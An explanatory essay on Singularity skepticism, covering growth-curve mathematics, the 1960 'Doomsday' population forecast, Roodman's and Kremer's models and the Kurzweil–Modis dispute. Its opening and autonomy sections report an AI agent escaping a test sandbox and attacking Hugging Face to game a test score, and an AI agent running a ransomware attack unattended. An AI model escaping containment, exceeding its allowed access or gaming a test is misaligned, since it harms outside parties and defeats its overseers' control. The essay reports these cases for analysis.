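# Skepticism about the technological Singularity: why progress may not run away, and why autonomous machines may come anyway

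## What the Singularity claims and what its skeptics deny

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control, usually because machines have begun to design better machines. Writers have argued about it since the middle of the twentieth century, nearly always as something still to come. In July 2026, however, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk posted nearly the same words on X that week, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both statements came shortly after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test.

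Many of the replies were about the word itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined it. He then tried the usual meanings and found that none fits, because people can still switch the systems off, nobody has merged with a computer, and no machine far surpasses every human at everything. Reporters supplied their own definitions. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, set the threshold at technology that can improve itself.

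Other industry leaders had used the word and related terms just as loosely. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March that human-level general intelligence had effectively arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was only in the "foothills" of the singularity. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Huang later dismissed singularity talk as "made up." The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed the claim, because Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that people had already lost control.

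Altman did have a meaning in mind, though a mild one. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the "takeoff" had started, but he expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He expected wonders to become routine along "one smooth curve." He called researchers' use of AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement," the loop in which AI contributes to its own successors. The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as 'terrifying'* reported that on the podcast he again denied there had been any single tipping point. But if no date on the curve differs in kind from any other, it is hard to see what could show that "we are in it" is false.

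### Three meanings of the word

Taken literally, the Singularity is a **vertical curve**. A mathematical function has a singularity where its value goes to infinity, and in a *finite-time singularity* that happens at a definite date. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten explained that machine intelligence would have to double in less and less time, until the doubling time reached zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

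Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that growth rates have risen over human history. Population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He accepted that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely, but thought the real question was whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before limits set in, which most people would count as a singularity anyway. Christiano seems right about the history, but Felten's point about the literal infinity still holds, because a model that predicts an infinite physical quantity on some date must stop describing the world before then.

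The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the **intelligence explosion**, a proposed mechanism for the Singularity, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his guess that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry looks much better today.

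The argument does not specify how much better each successor is, how long the design work takes or what it costs. A machine that spent ten years designing a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy every premise, but this progress would be too slow to call an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who counts himself among Good's followers on this point, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. He argued that an explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

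Each improvement leads to m further improvements on average. If m is below 1, a single improvement produces 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) improvements in all, counting itself. The total is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9, so the system improves itself for a while and then stalls. If m stays above 1, the sum has no bound, and only physical limits can stop the process. Even then, the growth curve need not turn vertical. If m is 1.1 and each round takes a year, the number of new improvements grows exponentially, by 10% a year.

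**A horizon.** In the remaining meaning, the Singularity is a limit on what people can know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, reasoned by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations much faster than we do would be as far from us as we are from the animals, and that beyond that point "our models must be discarded."

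Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In notes from 2003, included in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found the range reasonable, and it has four years left. He also knew that the word was older than his paper. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would merely be a glut of technical riches.

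People often run these meanings together, and Yudkowsky complained that their strong forms contradict one another. In place of the vertical curve, his own list has smooth accelerating change, the school of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and machines around 2045. Anyone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, out to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human minds will not speed the doubling up, which contradicts the explosion, and that the world after them is predictable, which contradicts the horizon. Altman's essay similarly places humanity "past the event horizon" and then predicts what will probably arrive in 2026 and 2027. The Week reported a reading by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that might rescue the phrase. Someone who falls into a black hole notices nothing on crossing its horizon, so Altman could be right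 even though nobody could tell at the time.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument depends on the shapes of curves. Let x be the quantity that grows, x₀ its starting value and t the time in years.

In *exponential growth*, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so dx/dt = kx and x = x₀e^(kt). The doubling time, ln 2/k, is constant. Felten's example is a bank account that pays 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years, which is as exponential as any growth in computing. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year follows x = 2^t.

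In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage growth rate rises with x. The simplest case is dx/dt = ax², with the solution x = x₀/(1 − ax₀t). At t = 1/(ax₀), the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. If x₀ = 1, a = 0.1 and t is in years, then x = 10/(10 − t). The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years.

In *logistic growth*, the S-curve, growth slows as x approaches a ceiling K, following the equation dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K). While x is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As x nears K, the term approaches 0 and growth levels off. If x has the same starting value and initial pace as in the yearly doubling, and the ceiling is 1,000, the solution is x = 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t)).

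| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 181 | 153 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | no value |

At year 5 the exponential and the logistic differ by about 3%, less than the error in most measurements of technology. By year 10 the exponential is twice the logistic. The logistic is steepest just before year 10, and *Models of singularity* (2011) lists a version of the idea in which the "singularity" is that inflexion point. Progress slows after it, so this version is nearly the opposite of a runaway.

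The hyperbola is the lowest of the curves for almost the whole decade. At year 9 it has reached only 10, while the exponential has reached 512. It overtakes the exponential less than four days before it becomes infinite. A low level of x is therefore poor evidence against hyperbolic growth, and a doubling time that keeps shrinking is the sign to look for.

A curve can become vertical even if growth depends on a power of x smaller than the square. Replacing x² with x^(1+ε) still gives infinity at a finite date for any constant ε above zero, though that date may be distant. With ε at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, it comes after 100 years instead of 10. Consistent with this, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in current models. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*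 describes a middle case, in which growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes vertical, as with 2^(t²).

An exponential has no end point. A quantity that doubles every year is about 10^30 times its original size after a century, but it is still finite and still doubling once a year. The phrase "an exponential reaching a limit" can therefore refer to either of two other kinds of growth. Logistic growth looks exponential early on but levels off at a ceiling, and hyperbolic growth approaches infinity at a finite date. Altman's remark that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind is true at every point on an exponential, so it doesn't show that 2026 is special.

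Anyone who extrapolates an exponential to date the Singularity is really dating a threshold, such as machines matching human ability, and still has to argue that something changes there. Skeptics who point out that no exponential lasts forever have to show where growth levels off, because an S-curve that flattens at a million times human ability would still produce everything Good predicted except infinite growth.

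### Autonomy and its degrees

*Autonomy* is a system's ability to pursue a task or goal over time without a person directing each step. It does not require superhuman intelligence. How autonomous a system is depends on how long it works unattended, how freely it picks its methods, whether it picks the goal, and whether it can keep itself running.

Two incidents that Shivam describes show how unevenly these can develop. The security firm Sysdig reported a ransomware attack in which an AI agent broke into a company's systems, diagnosed and fixed its own failed login within 31 seconds, encrypted more than 1,300 records and demanded payment, with no human at the keyboard. In the Hugging Face attack, the intruding agent took about 17,600 actions over several days and changed tactics whenever something blocked it. These agents had a good deal of freedom over their methods, but the goal in the OpenAI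 case was a test score that people had asked for. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge therefore classed the episode as reward hacking, the pursuit of a score by means its designers did not intend. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also involve AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, and that neither had happened.

The line between means and ends is less clear than these replies suggest, though they are partly right. Nobody at OpenAI asked for a break-in at another company. An agent that chooses to break in to achieve an assigned score has, in a sense, chosen an intermediate goal.

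Research work shows a further degree of autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude agents run an AI safety research problem from end to end, though people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. OpenAI's chief scientist has set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such a system would be autonomous in AI research, the activity Good's argument depends on.

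### No runaway, and autonomy all the same

The skeptical view combines two compatible claims, neither of which implies the other. The first is that progress will not run away, because it meets limits and each further step takes more resources than the last. The second is that human-made systems will become autonomous, acting and even improving themselves without anyone directing each step. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, comes close to holding both. He finds no evidence of a runaway cycle, but still wants businesses to ask what their systems can do unsupervised and whether autonomy is growing faster than their controls.

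Vinge described a world with neither a runaway nor autonomous machines, in which hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate the design work, and nothing ever "wakes up." In the 2003 notes, he said the strongest argument against a Singularity was that people may never learn to organize large software systems well enough to use the hardware they have. He offered a half-joking law for that case, in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware beneath it. Under this law, if hardware doubled every year, software would improve by the same fixed amount each year, and people might never build a machine that could be left alone with a task.

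Machines can be autonomous whether or not progress runs away. Good's machines design better machines with full autonomy, and the result is an intelligence explosion. But if m is 0.5, so that each gain leads to another half as large, the total improvement from equally autonomous machines levels off at twice the original gain. The outcome depends on the returns to their design work, and removing the human supervisor does not determine those returns.

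Progress could run away even without autonomous machines, with people in charge of every step. Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification," meaning better tools and closer links between people and computers, might be an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI. Yudkowsky illustrates the feedback loop with people who have brain-computer interfaces and use their improved minds to design the next interface. Progress would run away if each round led to the next quickly enough.

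Autonomy and a runaway therefore need different evidence. An AI agent that works unattended for a month is evidence of autonomy, but it doesn't by itself show whether the next improvement will be easier or harder than the last. Steadily shrinking doubling times would be evidence for a runaway, even if people still directed all of the work.

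## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

For centuries, world population had taken less and less time to double. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois extrapolated this trend in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026." They wrote that population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. When that day passed last month, a little over eight billion people were alive.

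Biologists usually modeled populations with the logistic curve, which assumes that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate, which lets them form coalitions and face nature together. A larger population might therefore be safer and live better than a small one. So they let the growth rate per person rise in proportion to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and estimated k from the data. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which becomes infinite at the date t₀.

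They fitted this to 24 population estimates running from the time of Christ almost to 1958. The best values were k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, which gives

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula is nearly a simple hyperbola because its exponent is so close to 1. Its typical error across their data points was about 7%. They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

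The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The fit's margin of five and a half years was too wide to identify a day. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) suspects that von Foerster and his coauthors chose t₀ somewhat informally and then fitted the other parameters, because a full nonlinear fit was laborious with a slide rule.

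### The curve against the count

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, so the formula gives 2.79 billion people. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, it gives 26.6 billion. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) provides the actual figures below up to 1990, and the World Bank series that Yakovenko used provides the figure for 2023.

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual or estimated (billions) | Curve compared with actual |
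| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.170 | 44% low |
| 1000 | 0.187 | 0.265 | 29% low |
| 1700 | 0.580 | 0.610 | 5% low |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 9% low |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% low |
| 2020 | 26.6 | under 8.06 | over 3 times too high |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | nearly 6 times too high |

For thirty years after publication, the real population was larger than the curve predicted. Umpleby titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population fell behind it only around 1993, about halfway to the date. The stated margin of error is too small to explain the gap since then. Moving t₀ to 2032, the latest date the margin allows, and leaving the other constants alone still gives 19.5 billion people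 for 2023.

The early rows also call for caution, because the curve is far below the estimates Kremer used for the first millennium, so "two millennia" overstates how long it fits. Yakovenko, who refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, found roughly exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, somewhat faster growth until about 1700, and a steep hyperbola only from then until 2000. He plotted 1/N against time, which gives a straight line that falls to zero if N is a hyperbola. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it.

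Yakovenko then replaced the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The new forecast deserves some of the same suspicion as the original, because its formula always puts the peak at the old singularity date. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

### More people, more inventions

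Von Foerster and his colleagues had an equation and a loose idea about coalitions. The economist Kremer supplied a mechanism and applied it to the past million years. The mechanism rests on two assumptions.

One idea, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. Kremer writes output as Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, α is less than 1 and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as population grows. Population grows until income drops to the level at which births equal deaths. Better technology therefore supports more people at the same income, and the growth rate of p equals the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). If α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

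Kremer's other assumption is that each person has the same chance of making an invention, whatever the size of the population, and that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, all of which everyone can use, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person.

Combining the two gives a percentage growth rate for population of g·p/(1 − α). This rate is proportional to the number of people, which is the hyperbolic case.

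Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Figures for prehistory are rough, but the tiny growth rates of that era are not in doubt.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice caps flooded the land bridges and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from one another. If more people make more inventions, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and fire-making, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds of that order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

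Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The simple model also predicts a population density for the Americas in 1500 that is about one-sixth of the estimate Kremer used. Still, the ordering is hard to explain if the rate of technological progress doesn't depend on population size.

### The link that broke

In the loop, more people produce more inventions, more inventions raise output, and more output leads to more people. The last step failed in rich societies, where extra output stopped leading to extra children.

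In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income while people are poor, then falls once they are well off, because parents' time becomes more valuable and children need more education. For most of history, technology improved so slowly that population kept up and income per person hardly moved. When inventions came faster, population could not keep up, and income per person rose. Eventually income passed the level above which people have fewer children, so the same acceleration that had raised incomes led to slower population growth. Demographers call this shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives the *demographic transition*.

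Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's paper. Population growth peaked in the 1960s. Roodman's account of the same work for general readers, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) cites about 2.3% in 1963. By 2020 the rate had fallen to about 1%. To stay on the 1960 curve, a population of 8.06 billion would have to grow by 4.3% a year.

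Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, would hold the population steady. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat," that would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

Kremer wrote after population growth had slowed, so he was partly explaining a slowdown he already knew about. He could not have learned much about it from his statistics alone. He tested for a break in the relationship at 1970 and found little evidence of one in his preferred regression, which gives more weight to longer periods, though an unweighted version did show a break. A quarter of a century after the growth rate peaked, the long-run curve still looked more or less intact. Births per woman would have given much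 earlier warning than total population.

The forecast supports skeptics by showing that growth can slow before it reaches the limits they usually cite. In 1960 the obvious limits were food and space, and "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death." Population growth fell below the forecast long before anything like that happened, because richer people chose smaller families. A feedback loop can fail at any of its links, so growth may slow for reasons unrelated to the expected limit.

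### World output and machine inventors

Economic growth has slowed less than population growth, and Roodman fitted a similar law to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, output y grows at a rate of roughly s·y^B + δ, plus random shocks for events such as plagues and wars. The terms s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Any value of B above zero can make output reach infinity in a finite time. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the term s·y^B by about 46%.

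When Roodman's model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain, but in the fitted model the chance of avoiding it forever is about 1 in 10^69. That probability is calculated by assuming the model is right, so it can't be used as evidence for the model.

Roodman also shows that the result doesn't depend on an exotic theory. Suppose an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles the first three over a generation, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. With four times as much to reinvest, every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold, to 36. This doesn't happen in standard growth models because labour and technology are assumed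 to grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman finds that once output feeds back into every input, steady growth is nearly impossible, and growth can run away even as ideas get harder to find.

The 2026 date is weak evidence about the world, because fits of this kind give dates decades apart depending on the data series and formula. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows that a curve fitted to world output from the year 1 to 1973 reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. For population, *Hominid evolution* (2010) arrived at about 2040 using data up to 2000, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy.

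Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given year and simulating forward. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the simulated range, so the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. All four values since 1990 were low in the range. The economist William Nordhaus has looked directly for acceleration in recent economic data.

The more serious problem is that the long record of output depends on the record of population. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so growth in output was mostly population growth. Roodman's starting value for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by $400 each. Much of the bend in his curve therefore comes from the feedback between population and output, which has since broken down. His worked example also requires output to produce more labour.

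Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth accelerated for ten thousand years because more output could produce more people. Since the demographic transition, more output has no longer led to more people, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that, where ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population can sustain only exponential growth, but faster-than-exponential growth can return if more output again leads to more people.

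Machines that invent could take the place of those people. A society that gets richer may have fewer children, but it can spend the extra income on computers to run more artificial researchers. More output would again lead to more inventors, and faster than before, because building a computer takes far less time than raising a scientist. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, though he expects no actual infinity. New inventions take time to spread, and in one of his simulations a booming economy exhausts its natural resources and collapses. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote a month before the doomsday date that hyperbolic growth was back "as a hypothesis about software," in models where AI replaces human researchers.

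The failure of the 1960 forecast can't refute that hypothesis, because the forecast failed when human fertility fell, and machines don't depend on fertility. The centuries of good fit don't support the hypothesis either, since people made all the inventions in that record. A feedback loop of machine inventors would depend on other things, including the supply of chips and energy and the difficulty of finding the next idea. If one of these starts to slow the loop, the curve of total progress may be among the last places where it shows.

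## Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve

The 1960 forecast extrapolated only population, while Kurzweil, the futurist who expects a Singularity in 2045, extrapolates technology as a whole. The physicist Theodore Modis, who assembled some of the historical data that Kurzweil uses, concludes from the same data that change is about as fast now as it will ever be.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage of either process produces the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves exponentially until its potential runs out. Engineers then switch to another method and growth continues. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress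 at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil put the figure at 20,000 because he thought the doubling was itself speeding up.

As part of his evidence, Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines built across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Engineers changed technology four times during this period, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected flat circuits to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional ones to replace them.

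Kurzweil also used milestone charts, as in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Each dot on a chart is a major event in the history of life or technology. One axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. The gap was two billion years from the origin of life to complex cells, but only fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. The dots lie close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar," to show that the line did not depend on his own choice of events.

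Kurzweil calculated from the computing trend that $1,000 would buy the raw processing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that nobody could tell their conversation from a human's. He chose 2045 for the Singularity because he expected machine intelligence as a whole to be about a billion times more powerful than all human brains by then, although his curve does nothing unusual in 2029 or 2045.

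### Double-exponential growth

In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil favoured *double-exponential growth*, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and found a literally vertical curve implausible. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) was surprised that growth at a rate of x² was enough to produce a singularity, though any power of x above 1 would also produce one.

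Kurzweil gave the equations in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose computing power is proportional to W. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, then dW/dt = cW, and W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computing also grows exponentially, as e^(gt). The equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W, and W grows in proportion to exp((c/g)·e^(gt)), a double exponential. The extra acceleration comes from the assumption about spending, so if spending levelled off, the model would go back to a plain exponential.

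Kurzweil did not predict infinite growth, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched his data. In the formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines, the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. It is about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

### Modis and the knee of the curve

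In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil had written that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve," where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. Modis objected that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves whenever someone rescales the vertical axis. To judge how much growth might remain, he asked how far up an S-curve a process could be while still looking like an exponential about to take off.

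When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a proportion p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis thought too large to overlook, so a trend that still looks exponential must be below about 13% of its ceiling. For a lower limit he used a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat or larger animals can trample until it reaches about a tenth of its final height. By analogy, he thought a process at less than 10% of its potential could not yet have a serious effect on society.

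Modis argued in *There Will Be No Singularity* that, on this reasoning, anything now at the knee of its curve can grow only 7 to 10 times larger. He placed the knees for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population at 7% to 13% of their ceilings, so each could grow at most 14-fold from that point.

The seedling is the weak step in Modis's argument, because a technology can matter a great deal while it is still far below 10% of its ceiling. Personal computers were already changing offices and homes in the early 1990s. By Modis's own account, the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled every two years for four decades from the early 1970s. That makes ten more doublings between 1992 and 2012, or about a thousandfold increase.

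### Milestones that are each half as old as the last

Modis's other argument uses the milestones themselves. He grouped 302 events from the various lists into 28 clusters, running from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the wait until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, the change each brings is inversely proportional to the wait that follows it. Modis fitted these values with a bell-shaped curve, the shape of a logistic's growth rate. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022), he places the logistic's halfway point, where change is fastest, at about 1990.

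After that peak, milestones should come further apart. Modis's curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. He also fitted an exponential to the same points, which put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. This curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each wait is about half the previous one, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time, as with a hyperbola. Under Kurzweil's law, the rate of progress doubles every decade but never becomes infinite. The missed dates therefore count more against a finite-time singularity than against Kurzweil.

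The regular spacing is suspicious in its own right. These are the latest milestones on Modis's list:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next (years) | Wait as a share of age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Democracy, city-states | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
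| Steam engine, political revolutions | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | | |

From the Big Bang to the electrical age, the gap between each milestone and the next is 35% to 75% of the earlier one's age, so each milestone is roughly half as old as the one before. Real acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could people's memory, if they recall recent times in finer detail than distant ones. Modis concedes that this memory effect alone would explain the exponential. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree.

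His method may strengthen the effect, because he sorted the events into time bins that get wider with age. Events in a list built this way will appear to crowd towards whatever year its author counts back from, here 2000. If the crowding had been real, the years after 2000 should have been full of milestones.

Combining fifteen lists removes less of this bias than Kurzweil supposed. Modis, who gathered them, wrote that only twelve were independent. He had added the dates to one list himself and made another from his own guesses, and a biology professor had posted some of the weaker data online as a class assignment. Even fifteen independent lists would share the bias if the people who made them all tended to remember recent events more readily.

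The same data only weakly support a peak. Much of the evidence that change had stopped accelerating comes from a single interval, the one after the transistor and nuclear energy, which lasted 45 years instead of the 25 that halving would have predicted. Modis himself called the logistic curve's slightly better fit a weak argument and put more weight on its forecasts.

### AI arrives ten years early

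For a while, Modis's S-curve matched events better than Kurzweil's exponential. In the 2022 paper, Modis noted that no milestone had appeared for 25 years, although five were due under the exponential. He suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology might qualify in 2033. Then, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. This was ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential had.

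So the S-curve was closer on the date and much closer on the number of milestones, but it did worse on whether change would speed up or slow down. Using Modis's earlier dates, the wait between the Internet and AI was 28 years instead of the predicted 38, and shorter than any wait before it. By his own measure, then, change was still accelerating after the supposed peak.

Modis refitted the curve, this time starting with the domestication of fire. The new fit puts the peak close to the AI milestone and the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. In 2002 he had concluded that "we are sitting on top of the world," and in 2025 he thought AI had reinforced that conclusion, although the peak had moved forward by one milestone. If the peak moves to the latest event each time he refits the curve, his curve is hard to distinguish from one that is still rising.

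The early arrival of AI also shows a problem with the measure. The change in complexity that Modis credits to the Internet depends on how soon the next milestone follows, so a wait of 28 years instead of 38 increases that change by about a third, even if the Internet itself is no different. The choice of events also remains subjective. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates for the new version, but his final list of 128 events includes 25 supplied by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

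Kurzweil's 2029 date has three years left, and it looks far less eccentric than it did in 2005. He was less successful at predicting how capable AI would be built. In 2001 he thought the most compelling route was to reverse-engineer the brain, eventually by sending blood-cell-sized robots through its capillaries to scan it. He also mentioned neural networks that would learn by reading the world's documents, which is much closer to what happened. He could use his curve of computing power to estimate when the hardware would be ready, but not to predict which of these methods would work.

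### How high is the ceiling?

Even if every exponential turns into an S-curve, its early part is little help in predicting where it will level off. Modis fitted S-curves to population over two different periods and got ceilings more than a hundredfold apart. The curve for the years 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people, while the one for the years 0 to 2000 has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. He put the uncertainty on the higher ceiling at up to 75% and said that such distant forecasts belong more to fiction than to science.

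Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of these disputes, give an example from technology. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to Internet use and tentatively predicted that it would settle at around 72% of Americans. It has since reached about 92%. Internet use at least can't exceed 100% of the population, but nobody knows the maximum for technological progress as a whole.

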